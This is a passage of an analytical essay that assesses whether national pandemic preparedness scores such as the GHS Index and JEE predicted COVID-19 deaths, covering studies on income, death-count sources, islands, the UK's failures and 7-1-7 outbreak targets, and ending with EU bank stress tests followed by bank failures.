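| Rapid response | -0.34 |
| Prevention | -0.32 |
| Health system | -0.29 |
| Detection and reporting | -0.25 |
| Compliance with international norms | -0.21 |

The risk environment score shares about 35% of its variation with the ratio, more than twice as much as the overall score does. The indicators one would expect to be closest to performance did badly. Exercising response plans had a correlation of -0.12 and emergency response operations had -0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. Poor measurement may again be the reason, and the result is still better than in the makers' 2021 analysis, where exercising plans was associated with more deaths.

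Each additional 5 points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.29 lower, or 0.21 lower when the regression included income per person. That 0.21 is about 12% of the average ratio across the world's population, which was 1.79.

Each regression included one measure and controlled only for income. Countries that score well in one category tend to score well in the others, so the coefficient of -0.19 for rapid response probably includes some of the benefit of a competent government or a good hospital system. Adding up the six coefficients would therefore count the same difference several times.

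Because they tested 57 measures, Ledesma and colleagues lowered their p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.0009. The overall score's p-value is 0.0015, slightly above the threshold, and the only category that passes is the risk environment. They still report a link for the overall score and five of the six categories because the confidence intervals exclude zero. They describe those intervals as adjusted for the stricter threshold, but most would have to be wider if they were. I would not make too much of this for the overall score, because a researcher who had tested only that measure would regard 0.0015 as strong evidence.

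The main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, but the 2019 edition gave nearly the same result. The 2021 edition is an odd choice for a test of prediction because the raters finished it after the pandemic had begun, so a country could have earned points for something it built in response. The link was slightly stronger, at -0.27 per 5 points, after adjustment for how strict each government's restrictions were.

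Three of the eight authors worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the organisations that make the index, and a fourth, Jennifer Nuzzo, had helped to lead the 2019 edition. The paper declares no competing interests. Readers should know about these connections, but they are not a reason to dismiss the work, because the data are public and the paper's summary reports the check that most weakens its case.

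### Three estimates of the same deaths

For that check, Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's excess death estimates with those from the WHO and from *The Economist*'s statistical model. The link between higher index scores and lower mortality disappeared with both. After adjustment for income, a score 5 points higher was associated with a ratio 0.07 higher using the WHO's estimates and 0.01 higher using *The Economist*'s, and neither difference was statistically significant. Of the index's six categories, only the risk environment was still associated with lower mortality.

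The sources disagree most about the countries that matter most for this test, those with index scores below 40. For these countries, IHME generally estimates two to three times as many excess deaths as the WHO does. Country H is in this situation, and its ratio falls from 1.6 to 0.8 if the true number of deaths is half the estimate.

Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the WHO and *The Economist* rely too much on reported deaths, because those two sources' ratios correlate moderately with the reported figures and IHME's don't. Reported deaths were far too low in some places. In Zambia, a study that tested people after death found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count.

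This shows that the official count was wrong, but not that IHME's correction is the right size. Almost all of sub-Saharan Africa and much of Asia lack a usable count of deaths from all causes, so all three groups use a model to estimate deaths there from other facts about each country. Such a model can itself create a link with the index. For example, if it predicts many deaths wherever health care is weak, countries with low scores will get high death estimates regardless of how many people actually died.

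The paper's claim that its analysis "confirms the expected relationship" is too strong, because the result depends on one of three reputable sources and nobody has the records to show which is best. With all three, however, better-prepared countries no longer appear to have done worse once deaths are corrected for undercounting and age.

### Do countries with high scores count more of their dead?

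If detection bias produced the early results, countries with higher scores should have recorded a larger share of their COVID-19 deaths. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues tested this in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) by dividing each country's reported deaths by IHME's estimate of the true number.

Worldwide, countries reported about 39% of COVID-19 deaths up to the end of 2021. The share was 75% in high-income countries and 9% in sub-Saharan Africa. Countries reported a much smaller share of infections, at 5% worldwide, 28% in high-income countries and less than 0.5% in sub-Saharan Africa.

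Among countries of similar income, those with scores 10% higher tended to have death counts 10.6% more complete. For a country with the average score of about 45, 10% is 4.5 points. If that country reported half its deaths, a country of similar income that scored 4.5 points higher would be expected to report about 55%. The JEE gave a somewhat stronger result.

The effect differs by income group. A 10% higher score was associated with a death count 19% more complete in low-income countries and 25% more complete in lower-middle-income ones. In high-income countries the difference was 2%, which could be chance. Detection bias can therefore explain a good part of the early worldwide results, which compared rich countries like Sweden with poor ones like Chad. It can't explain much of the results among OECD members in May 2020 or in Europe that summer. More likely explanations there are that the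 virus arrived early and that the studies counted deaths early in the pandemic.

Ledesma and colleagues then repeated the comparison of scores and deaths, making one correction at a time. The table shows the difference in death rates associated with a 10% higher score among countries of similar income, 100 and 300 days into each country's epidemic.

| Deaths | Index, 100 days | Index, 300 days | JEE, 100 days | JEE, 300 days |
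|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | +3% | +9% | +1% | +6% |
| Corrected for undercounting | -7% | -1% | -13% | -8% |
| Corrected for undercounting and age | -16% | -10% | -19% | -15% |

Only the figures in the last row are distinguishable from zero, and the -10% is borderline. Each correction moves the result in the direction expected from the example of G and H, and by a similar amount for both scorecards. This agreement is useful because the scorecards have different weaknesses.

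These results are less independent of the 2023 ones than they look, because both papers use IHME's death estimates. If IHME overestimates deaths in poor countries, it makes those countries' records look less complete and their outcomes look worse. Two checks point to this problem. When the researchers compared excess deaths with reported deaths using all three sources, the index was linked to undercounting only in IHME's figures. The number of tests a country carried out, which doesn't have to be estimated with a model, was not linked to the overall score. I strongly suspect that countries with better laboratories and registries do count more of their dead, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

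### Is income a confounder or part of preparedness?

In May 2024, the same journal published a reply to the 2023 paper, *Assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness measures*, in which Dieleman, Murray and colleagues (2024) argued that such assessments "must properly account for national income". Two of the reply's four authors, Thomas Bollyky and Erin Hulland, were the lead authors of the Lancet study, which had found no link between preparedness and outcomes. Joseph Dieleman, who works at IHME, had earlier described looking for such a link to a reporter for Devex's *How did pandemic preparedness measures get it so wrong*: "We tortured the data looking for a relationship." The two groups used death estimates from the same institute but reached opposite conclusions. A month later, the 2023 team responded in *Authors' reply to 'assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness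 measures'* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2024).

The 2023 paper did adjust for income, so the dispute turns on the word "properly". Part of the difficulty is technical. Ledesma and colleagues appear to have entered income in plain dollars in 2023, so that an extra $1,000 counts the same in Malawi as in Switzerland. Health tends to follow multiples of income instead, so that a doubling matters about equally at any level. An invented example shows why this is important:

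| Income per person | Preparedness score | Mortality ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 30 | 4 |
| $4,000 | 40 | 3 |
| $16,000 | 50 | 2 |
| $64,000 | 60 | 1 |

Every time income quadruples, the score rises by 10 and the ratio falls by 1. If income causes both changes and preparedness does nothing, a researcher who adjusts for income in dollars will still find that the ratio falls by exactly 1 for every 10 points of score, and that income adds nothing. That is backwards, because the adjustment assumes that each extra dollar has the same effect, when in fact each quadrupling does. A researcher who uses the logarithm of income, which rises by the same amount with each quadrupling, will find that income accounts for the ratios just as well as the score does.

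*Covid-19 related excess mortality* (2026) finds that age-adjusted excess deaths fall as the logarithm of income rises, perhaps levelling off among the richest countries. Some of the -0.21 in the 2023 paper may therefore be due to income, though probably not all of it. The 2024 study of data completeness adjusted for the logarithm of average income from 2015 to 2019 and still found 16% fewer deaths at 100 days and 10% fewer at 300, but it covered a shorter period and counted COVID-19 deaths instead of excess deaths.

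The other part of the dispute would remain even if everyone used logarithms. Money pays for laboratories, epidemiologists and hospital beds, which a preparedness scorecard measures. Money also pays for early vaccine orders, uncrowded housing and jobs that people can do from home, which the scorecard mostly leaves out.

If income saves lives mainly through the second list, it is a confounder, and leaving it out would make the score look more useful than it is. If income works mainly through the first list, adjusting for it can make the score look less useful, because the scores are imprecise, especially when raters have only public documents to go on. Income then serves as another rough measure of the same laboratories and hospital beds, and the regression attributes part of their effect to income.

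Both are surely true to some degree. In the 2023 figures, the coefficient per 5 points is -0.29 without adjusting for income and -0.21 after adjusting for it. If the treatment of income were the only problem, and dollars were the right scale for it, the true coefficient would be between these two values.

A donor deciding whether to pay for laboratories needs the figure adjusted for income, even if it is somewhat too low. An insurer can use the unadjusted figure, but should check whether the score predicts better than a free list of countries ranked by income. Among Goldschmidt's 20 European countries, the score did no better than income.

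The risk environment category makes the question even harder, because it counts towards the overall score yet closely tracks income. Its link with deaths also held in every check in the 2023 paper. A sceptic can say that the index predicts deaths mainly through the category least related to epidemics. A defender can answer that a government's competence is part of its readiness, so the makers were right to include it. In the 2023 results, the other five categories still had coefficients between -0.09 and -0.19 after adjustment for income, but none passed the strict threshold.

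### Islands and everyone else

New Zealand, Iceland and many small Pacific states had few deaths, and their index scores ranged from middling to very low. Boyd, Baker and Wilson (2025), in *Global Health Security Index and COVID-19 pandemic mortality 2020–2021*, suspected that including such countries obscured a link between scores and deaths elsewhere. They analysed 47 islands separately from 142 other countries and territories, counting the United Kingdom and Singapore as islands.

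Their design avoids several weaknesses of the earlier work. They used the 2019 edition of the index, which the pandemic could not have influenced. They used the logarithm of income, and cited the reply by Dieleman and colleagues among their reasons for a new analysis. They also adjusted for corruption, which makes the test of the index stricter because corruption overlaps with the risk environment.

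Among non-island countries, higher scores were clearly associated with fewer age-standardised excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. For a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score 10 points higher predicted 26.7 fewer deaths per 100,000. The predicted difference is larger for countries with higher death rates, because Boyd, Baker and Wilson analysed the cube root of the rates to limit the influence of a few extreme values. At the non-island average of 193 per 100,000, it is about 42. Income, corruption and the index together explained 48% of the variation among 128 countries.

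Higher scores in five of the six categories were linked to lower mortality; the exception was compliance with international norms. The link was again strongest for the risk environment. Scores had no robust link with economic growth during the pandemic.

Among islands, the overall score had no link with deaths. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, less than a third of the figure for other countries. A likely reason is exposure, meaning how much of the hazard reaches a country regardless of its preparation. A country surrounded by water can keep a virus out, in which case the quality of its laboratories has little effect on deaths.

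Boyd, Baker and Wilson give much of the credit to border controls, but the evidence is mixed. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (2025), by Boyd, Baker and other colleagues, groups countries by their use of the strictest level of border closure. Islands that used it more than the median had 42 excess deaths per 100,000, and those that used it less had 103, which fits the theory, but the nine islands that never used it had only 28. Among non-islands, heavier users had slightly more deaths than lighter users (221 against 204), and the countries that never used it had the fewest (98). Governments may have closed their borders because they were already in trouble, or because they had few other defences.

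Researchers introduced the exception for islands after seeing how well they did, and nobody in 2019 had said that the index applied only to countries with land borders. The split is still sensible, and researchers can't change which countries are islands to fit the death counts. The deaths also come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which IHME coordinates. This version uses newer methods than the estimates in the 2023 paper, including six different baselines for normal mortality, but it still relies on models where records are missing. The new comparison therefore addresses the objections about income and the edition of the index better than the one about the death counts.

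### Countries of similar wealth

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided modelled death counts by including only countries with unbroken monthly records of deaths from January 2015 to December 2024. Of the 127 countries in the database they used, 63 qualified, and 59 of those had index scores.

The researchers extended each country's trend in deaths from 2015 to 2019 to get an expected number for each later year. They then divided the difference between actual and expected deaths by expected deaths. A country with 110,000 deaths where the trend predicted 100,000 has an excess of 10%. Dividing by expected deaths removes much of the effect of age, because older populations have more deaths in any year.

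Across all 59 countries, higher scores on the 2021 index were associated with lower excess mortality in both 2020 and 2021. From 2022 to 2024 there was little or no link, but there was also much less excess mortality to explain. The result for the first two years is valuable because it doesn't depend on estimates of unrecorded deaths.

Jang and colleagues then split the countries into advanced and emerging economies, using the International Monetary Fund's classification. Within each group the link weakened, and in most years it was not statistically significant. Advanced economies scored 58 on average and emerging ones 47, with the widest gap in the risk environment scores, at 76 against 60. Much of the overall link therefore reflected differences between advanced and emerging economies. Jang and colleagues conclude that the index works better as a sign of a country's broader institutional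 and economic strength than as a predictor of deaths among comparable countries.

That may be right, but the data can't rule out a modest link within the groups. If the groups are about equal in size, each has around 30 countries, and a correlation across 30 countries must reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant. The correlation in the 2023 paper was only slightly stronger than that, even though it was measured across the whole world, where scores vary far more than within either group. Rich countries are also overrepresented among the 59, because poor countries rarely have ten years of complete monthly records.

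Jang and colleagues also put all six categories into a single model for 2021, along with the type of economy as a rough adjustment for wealth. Only early detection and the risk environment were significantly linked to lower excess mortality. The detection result is among the better evidence for the scorecards, because detection is a technical capacity that a health ministry can build, and its link remained significant with the risk environment and type of economy in the model. However, the categories are correlated with one another, so different ones might be significant in another sample.

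The 2024 study by Ledesma and colleagues also has results by income group, which cover more countries but use the modelled deaths again. Before vaccines arrived, a score 10% higher went with 10% fewer age-standardised COVID-19 deaths in low-income countries, 22% fewer in lower-middle-income countries, 9% fewer in upper-middle-income countries and 13% fewer in high-income countries. None of the four results is statistically significant alone, but all point the same way, and an average that gives more weight to the more precise ones is about 12% fewer deaths, with a 95% interval from roughly 5% to 19%. Although a non-significant result in one group is weak evidence against a link, the four results together are some evidence for one. If IHME's estimates are too high for the less prepared countries within each group, the 12% average is too high as well.

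The studies compare as follows:

| Study | Index edition | Outcome | Adjusted for | Result for higher scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledesma and colleagues, 2023 | 2021 (2019 similar) | Excess deaths 2020–2021, IHME estimates | Age, income | Lower mortality |
| The same, other death estimates | 2021 | Excess deaths, WHO or *The Economist* | Age, income | No link |
| Ledesma and colleagues, 2024 | 2021 (2019 similar) | Share of COVID-19 deaths reported | Log of income | More complete counts |
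| The same, deaths | 2021 | COVID-19 deaths in the first 300 days, IHME estimates | Age, log of income | Lower mortality, borderline |
| Boyd, Baker and Wilson, 2025, non-islands | 2019 | Excess deaths 2020–2021, Global Burden of Disease estimates | Age, log of income, corruption | Lower mortality |
| The same, islands | 2019 | The same | The same | No link |
| Jang and colleagues, 2026, all 59 countries | 2021 | Excess deaths as a share of expected deaths, 2020 and 2021 | Nothing further | Lower mortality |
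| The same, within each type of economy | 2021 | The same measure, 2020 to 2024 | Type of economy | Weaker, mostly not significant |

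## Why high-scoring countries did badly, and how the scorecards changed

A correlation across 183 countries can show that preparedness scores are only weakly linked to deaths, but finding where a well-prepared country went wrong requires looking at individual cases. People usually cite the United States, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and the details of each are more complicated than the usual accounts.

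### The United States and New Zealand

The United States scored 98.2 out of 100 for detection and reporting in 2019, but testing was among the first things to go wrong there. According to a 2023 paper by Ledesma and colleagues, institutional rules stopped the country from mobilising its diagnostic equipment quickly. States then adopted different control measures, and mixed messages may have made people less willing to comply. The raters were right to give the country points for its laboratories, but a list of laboratories doesn't show how long a new test will take to get permission.

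New Zealand scored only 54.0, yet its age-adjusted mortality ratio was among the four lowest of the 57 high-income countries in the 2023 paper, while the United States ranked 41st. Ledesma and colleagues credit leaders who coordinated many institutions as events unfolded, prioritized vulnerable groups, approved new tools quickly and explained the restrictions well enough to win broad support. The difference showed slightly in the index's risk environment category, where New Zealand was in the top 20 of the 57 countries and the United States was 30th, but in 2019 that category had the lowest weight of the six.

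The leadership explanation is probably true, but these cases support it less than they seem to. Ledesma and colleagues name three successes, New Zealand, Australia and Iceland. None has a land border, and countries without one generally did well. The governor of Ohio did not have New Zealand's option of closing the border and waiting. People also tend to judge leadership by its results, so calling a government's leadership strong can mean little more than that few people died.

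### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom is an island country and also scored highly, with 77.9 overall and 91.9 for rapid response. In 2019 people at home and abroad widely believed that it was one of the best-prepared countries in the world. After taking more than 200 witness statements, the public inquiry chaired by Hallett concluded in its first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), that the country was "ill prepared" for any catastrophic emergency, let alone the Covid-19 pandemic.

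Her best-known finding is that the country "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Officials had spent years planning for influenza. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and ministers and officials virtually abandoned it as soon as they had to use it. The strategy paid too little attention to preventing spread, and the country had no system of testing, tracing and isolation that it could expand in an emergency. These two failures are linked, because planners who don't expect to stop a disease have little reason to prepare for mass contact tracing.

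Hallett also complains of "reams of documentation", much of it outdated, bureaucratic and full of jargon. This is a problem for an index that awards points based on public documents. A rater can confirm that a country has a pandemic plan, but can't judge whether the plan suits the next pandemic without knowing something about that pandemic.

In 2016 the government ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. Peters, in *Lloyd*, quotes the final report's finding that preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". By June 2020 the government had completed eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. Scotland's record was better, but eight were still incomplete when the virus arrived. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?*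 lists the fitting of protective masks and extra capacity in social care among them.

Brexit was one reason for the delay. According to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*, the follow-up to Cygnus was already two years behind schedule in 2019, when officials had to plan for shortages of food, fuel and medicine if Britain left the European Union without a deal. The inquiry also heard that central government had kept the lessons secret from local government.

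So an exercise in 2016 gave a more accurate picture of British readiness than an international ranking did in 2019. But organisers design exercises to find problems, and most exercises probably find some, so a critical report doesn't distinguish a badly prepared country from a well-prepared one. The number of recommendations left open is more informative. Fourteen were still open four years later, and anyone with access to the list could have counted them before the pandemic. Hallett wants each government to publish the findings of an exercise within three months and a plan of action within six, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. People outside government could then check how many recommendations were still open.

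### "Necessary but not sufficient"

In *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) draw on cases like these to defend the scorecards. They accept that leadership and trust mattered a great deal and that the scorecards mostly fail to capture them. But they argue that the scorecards are still worth keeping because their purpose is to find gaps that must be closed for a good response, even though closing them doesn't guarantee one.

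They also argue that a treaty can oblige a country to build a laboratory network, but countries "cannot hold one another accountable for having good political leadership". The WHO developed the self-assessment form, SPAR, mainly to hold countries to their obligations under the International Health Regulations. A measure that included leadership would be useless for that purpose, however well it predicted deaths.

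This works well for SPAR but less well for the GHS Index, which a private organisation publishes without the consent of the countries it scores, and which already covers government effectiveness and public confidence. Donors and neighbouring countries also have good reason to ask whether a government is likely to use its laboratories, even if no treaty requires it to.

The larger problem with calling a capacity "necessary but not sufficient" is that such a capacity should still predict outcomes on average, just less strongly than if it were sufficient. Suppose a country loses 100 people per 100,000 if it has both good laboratories and leaders who would use them, and 200 if it lacks either. If half of the countries with laboratories and half of those without have such leaders, the countries with laboratories will lose 150 per 100,000 on average and the others will lose 200. When a score shows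 no link at all with outcomes, its defenders need to explain why. Perhaps hardly any leaders used the capacity, high-scoring countries had worse leaders, bad data hid the link, or the raters measured the wrong things.

Stoto and colleagues offer several reasonable explanations of this kind, such as incomplete death counts and the use of a single total for a pandemic that changed character several times. But they also cite the 2023 result by Ledesma and colleagues as a sign that the GHS Index measures something real, and that result relies on the comparison with mortality that they consider inappropriate. If they accept a link with mortality as evidence for an index, they also have to accept the lack of one as evidence against it.

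If a score isn't meant to predict performance, other evidence has to show that the gaps it finds are worth closing, and there is some. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites a study covering 2010 to 2016 in which a 10% higher score was associated with 14% to 20% fewer cross-border infectious disease threats. This finding concerns ordinary outbreaks, which are much more common than pandemics, and wealth could explain part of the association.

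Evidence from within a single country avoids many of the problems of comparing countries. *Association between delayed outbreak identification and SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality* followed long-term care homes in Ontario, which had the same provincial government and the same system for recording deaths, from March to November 2020. Where staff identified an outbreak late, the odds of infection within 30 days were 2.7 times as high as where they identified it early in the first wave, and 3.6 times as high in the second. In a simulation where every home identified its outbreaks early, deaths fell from 2,219 to 1,522, or by 31%. Homes that notice outbreaks early may also be better run in other ways, so 31% probably overstates the effect of early detection, but it would be surprising if there were no effect.

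Evidence of this kind supports particular capacities, especially detection, but not a total score that adds up 140 answers. A scorecard could provide it for each question. The GHS Index's questions were chosen mainly on the basis of expert judgement and existing WHO standards.

### What the makers changed

The GHS Index grew from 140 questions in 2019 to 171 in 2021 and 190 in the 2026 edition, which covers only Africa. In 2021 its makers also replaced the experts' weights with equal ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says it did this because nobody knows for certain which factors matter most, and because the pandemic had shown that the health system and the risk environment deserved more weight. The second reason is only half right, because the risk environment rose from 12.8% to 16.7% but the health system already had 16.7% in 2019. Detection and rapid response each fell from 19.2% to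 16.7%. Cheng and colleagues object to these equal weights for the same reason they object to SPAR's.

Many of the new questions cover things that went wrong in 2020. The 2021 edition included questions on trust in medical advice, supply chains for laboratories and health workers, openness with surveillance data, and paid sick leave. The third edition of the JEE, which visiting experts check, added items on finding extra staff and managing logistics in an emergency, and on keeping ordinary health services running.

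These are sensible additions, but the questions added to the index did little to explain COVID-19 deaths. The 2023 paper by Ledesma and colleagues used the 2021 edition, and its results include several of them:

| Subject of the new questions | Correlation with the mortality ratio | Change in the ratio per 5 points, adjusted for income |
|---|---|---|
| Open surveillance data | -0.31 | -0.04 |
| Trust in medical and health advice | -0.22 | -0.01 |
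| Supply chains for the health system | -0.22 | -0.06 |
| Laboratory supply chains | -0.20 | +0.02 |

None of the adjusted figures is distinguishable from zero. This is a poor result, because the makers added these questions in response to COVID-19, when they already knew a good deal about which countries had done badly.

A good result would not have meant much either, because when the makers of an index choose questions and weights after seeing an event, the index tends to fit that event, including the parts that were due to chance. Only events after publication can test it fairly. The revision seems to have made little difference here, since Ledesma and colleagues got nearly the same overall result with the 2019 edition. But no one yet knows how well the 2021 edition or the third JEE edition predicts performance.

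The 2026 edition's workbook includes scores for 2019 and 2021, but it recalculates them to fit the new questions and rescales them to the 54 African countries. For a few questions, it also assumes that a country without a capacity in 2026 did not have it earlier either. This hides any capacity that a country had and then lost, and makes progress look slightly better than it was. A test on COVID-19 therefore has to use the scores originally published in October 2019.

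### A measure of capacity, with no ranking

The African edition doesn't rank countries. Under the heading "Measuring capacities not predicting outcomes", the GHS Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026) explains that the index can't predict how leaders will use the capacities they have, or whether citizens will trust them. This describes the index better than the label "most prepared" on the 2019 map. But the same passage opens with the claim that most countries with higher scores had lower pandemic mortality than those with lower scores. The makers are thus claiming some predictive success for an index they say doesn't predict outcomes. The evidence for that claim depends on whose death estimates one uses.

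The results also show that governments can improve detection, reporting and biosecurity in five years, but not their risk environment. The average African score rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5, and 52 of the 54 countries improved by at least a point. The average detection and reporting score rose by 20 points, and South Africa raised its biosecurity score from 6 to 54. The average risk environment score fell by 1.7 points.

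A country can gain points fairly quickly by writing regulations or starting a training programme, but it can't become well governed or less unequal as quickly. Stoto and colleagues would answer that this is why a scorecard should concentrate on the things a health ministry can fix, which is good advice for a health ministry. But the risk environment had the strongest link with COVID-19 deaths, so a rise of 9 points may not have made these countries correspondingly safer in a pandemic.

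### Do exercises help, or do the questions about them fail?

The index already gave points for exercises, which are one way to watch what a country does instead of relying on its plans and laboratories, which may be too far from performance. In the 2023 paper, those points had almost no relationship with mortality (-0.12 for exercising response plans and -0.03 for emergency response operations).

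These figures are weaker evidence against exercises than they look. After adjustment for income, each 5-point increase in the score for exercising plans was associated with a mortality ratio 0.11 lower, the same as for the whole prevention category. The interval runs from -0.29 to +0.06, so the estimate is compatible with a large benefit or with none.

There is also good reason to doubt countries' reports that a plan or committee exists. In 2015, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, WHO teams visited countries elsewhere to check whether they could cope with an imported case. *Joint External Evaluation*, a history of the evaluation that grew out of this experience, gives the results for the WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region. In their annual reports, 84% of the countries assessed had claimed to have contingency plans for ports and airports, but the teams found such plans in 30%. All had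 reported a committee that brought the relevant ministries together, but the teams found one in 25%. GHS Index raters look for public evidence instead of relying on governments' own reports, but they too can usually establish only that a plan exists or that an exercise took place.

An invented example shows how much information this can lose. Suppose 30 of 100 countries hold exercises, but only 10 of them fix the problems they find. In the next epidemic, those 10 countries average 100 deaths per 100,000 people, and the other 90 average 200. Death rates vary around these averages because of age, geography and luck, with a standard deviation of 100. A question about whether a country holds exercises would have a correlation with deaths of only about -0.15, even though holding exercises and fixing the problems halves the death rate. A question about whether a country fixes the problems would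 have a correlation of about -0.29.

The correlation of -0.15 is close to the real one of -0.12. Useless exercises would also produce a correlation near zero, so the index can't show whether exercises work. Such a question gets cases like Britain after 2016 wrong, because Britain held the exercise but left most of the recommendations undone.

There is little direct evidence that exercises improve responses. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, reports that countries which had practised together said this had improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, but these are the participants' own judgements, with no comparison group. Participants also gave the exercises their lowest marks for identifying key gaps, which is the main reason to use an exercise as a test. *Systematic review on the current state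 of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* selected 29 papers and favoured exercises, but called for more rigorous evaluation.

Part of the problem is that large public health emergencies are rare, so researchers can do little statistical testing of what predicts a good response, as *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* points out. By the time of that paper, the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002, but the evidence that the spending had improved the response to disasters was mostly anecdotal.

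### Timing real outbreaks

Small outbreaks are fairly common, and health ministries can time how they handle each one. Resolve to Save Lives' *The 7-1-7 target* sets a time limit for each of three steps. A country should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the public health authorities within 1 day of detecting it, and complete a set of early response actions within the next 7 days, for a maximum of 15 days in total.

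The limits have a rationale, which the 7-1-7 Alliance's *Why 7-1-7?* (2023) sets out. Most of the priority diseases in WHO guidance for Africa have an incubation period of 7 days or less. The International Health Regulations already require countries to notify the WHO of an emergency within 24 hours. The response counts as complete only when the country has done seven things:

- started an investigation
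- assessed the severity and risk
- confirmed the cause in a laboratory
- begun treating patients and controlling infection in health facilities
- begun countermeasures in the affected communities
- begun informing the public
- set up a way to coordinate the work

In a review of 41 outbreaks in five countries, 54% met the target for detection, 71% for notification and 49% for response, and 27% met all three. If the steps were unrelated, one would expect about 19% to meet all three (0.54 × 0.71 × 0.49), so outbreaks that went well at one step tended to go well at the others.

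These times are much closer to performance than anything in the GHS Index. *Association between timeliness of detection, notification and response* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether speed goes with better outcomes, using data from 84 outbreaks in Uganda between 2017 and 2022. Late detection was strongly associated with more cases, more deaths and longer outbreaks, but slow notification was associated with fewer cases and deaths. The time to the first response made no significant difference.

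The researchers think the odd result on notification probably arose because officials report large and deadly outbreaks faster. That makes sense, and it strengthens the result on detection. Deadly outbreaks should also be easier to notice, which would make early detection appear to go with more deaths, but the study found the opposite. The same bias could be hiding a benefit from fast responses. Still, an outbreak that nobody notices for a month has had time to grow, and it may also have started in a district with poor clinics, where more patients would have died anyway. Resolve to Save Lives, which designed the target and took part in the study, describes the findings as evidence that faster detection "leads to" fewer deaths, but an association in 84 outbreaks doesn't establish that one causes the other.

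The study also compares speed with the outcome of the same outbreak, but a preparedness measure has the harder task of predicting how a country will handle the next one. The evidence on this is mixed. *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies* examined 81 outbreaks in Uganda and found that the strongest predictors of speed were frequent experience of similar outbreaks and whether the disease was a viral haemorrhagic fever, such as Ebola. In Zambia, 60% of cholera outbreaks met the full target, compared with 33% for mpox and unfamiliar hazards, according to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026).

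So a country that has handled a disease well is likely to handle the next outbreak of it well, but its record is a much less reliable guide to how it will handle a new disease. A ministry that can handle a cholera outbreak in a week may be as unprepared for a new respiratory virus as British influenza planners were.

It is also not yet clear that adopting the target makes countries faster. The 7-1-7 Alliance concludes from some 1,700 outbreaks that countries that study their own responses get better at them. But the data for four of the five countries start in the year of adoption or later, so there is no earlier record for comparison. South Sudan's data go back to 2013 but cover only 18 outbreaks. Detection was also improving before the target existed. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* found that the median time to detect an outbreak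 in the region fell from 14 days in 2017 to 4 in 2019, while the time to notify rose from 1 day to 4.

Time targets could also share the weakness of self-assessment. Somebody has to decide afterwards when an outbreak emerged, and a ministry can turn a failure into a success by setting that date a few days later. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Digital Toolkit* advises that the method works best when reviews are honest and nobody is punished for the results. WHO guidance now includes the target in its reviews of early action, which fits that advice. But the Pandemic Fund, which pays for preparedness in poorer countries, has also included the target in its framework for measuring results, as Resolve to Save Lives notes with approval. If funding may depend on meeting the target, ministries have a reason to choose favourable dates.

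## Bank ratings and factory audits that were followed by a crisis

Outsiders grade the safety of thousands of banks and factories, and each group varies less than countries do. If preparedness scores predicted performance in the pandemic poorly mainly because countries differ so much, bank and factory grades should be better predictors.

### How a bank stress test works

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in an imagined crisis and whether it could absorb the loss. Losses first reduce the bank's capital, the money that belongs to its owners. Supervisors divide this capital by the bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments with the riskier ones counted more heavily. The bank passes if the ratio stays above a threshold.

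Suppose a bank has €8 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a capital ratio of 8%. In the test's imagined crisis, it loses €2.5 billion and the ratio drops to 5.5%, below the 6% needed to pass. But if the supervisors count another €1 billion that the bank has announced it will raise, the ratio is 6.5% and the bank passes.

In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) published stress test results for 91 banks, which held 65% of the EU's banking assets. *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) describes a scenario that combined a two-year recession with a fall in the value of government bonds. In that scenario, seven banks fell below the 6% capital threshold, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion.

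In CEBS's recession scenario, the EU economy had zero growth in 2010 and shrank by 0.4% in 2011. It had shrunk by 4.2% in 2009. CEBS called its assumptions extreme. They were hardly that, though they were harsher than they look because a second recession would have hit banks already weakened by the first.

### The Irish banks and Dexia

The European Banking Authority (EBA) replaced CEBS in 2011 and ran a new test that July, with a stricter definition of capital and a threshold of 5%. Eight banks fell below it. Several banks that passed one of the two tests soon needed a great deal of money:

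| Bank | Test result | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Allied Irish Banks (AIB) | Above 6% in 2010 | Needed a further €13.3 billion in March 2011 |
| Bank of Ireland | Above 6% in 2010 | Needed a further €5.2 billion in March 2011 |
| Dexia | Ranked 13th of 91 in 2011 | Rescued in October 2011, with guarantees of up to €90 billion |
| Bankia (Spain) | 5.4% in 2011 | Nationalised in May 2012, and asked for €19 billion |
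| SNS Bank (Netherlands) | 7% in 2011 | Nationalised in early 2013 |

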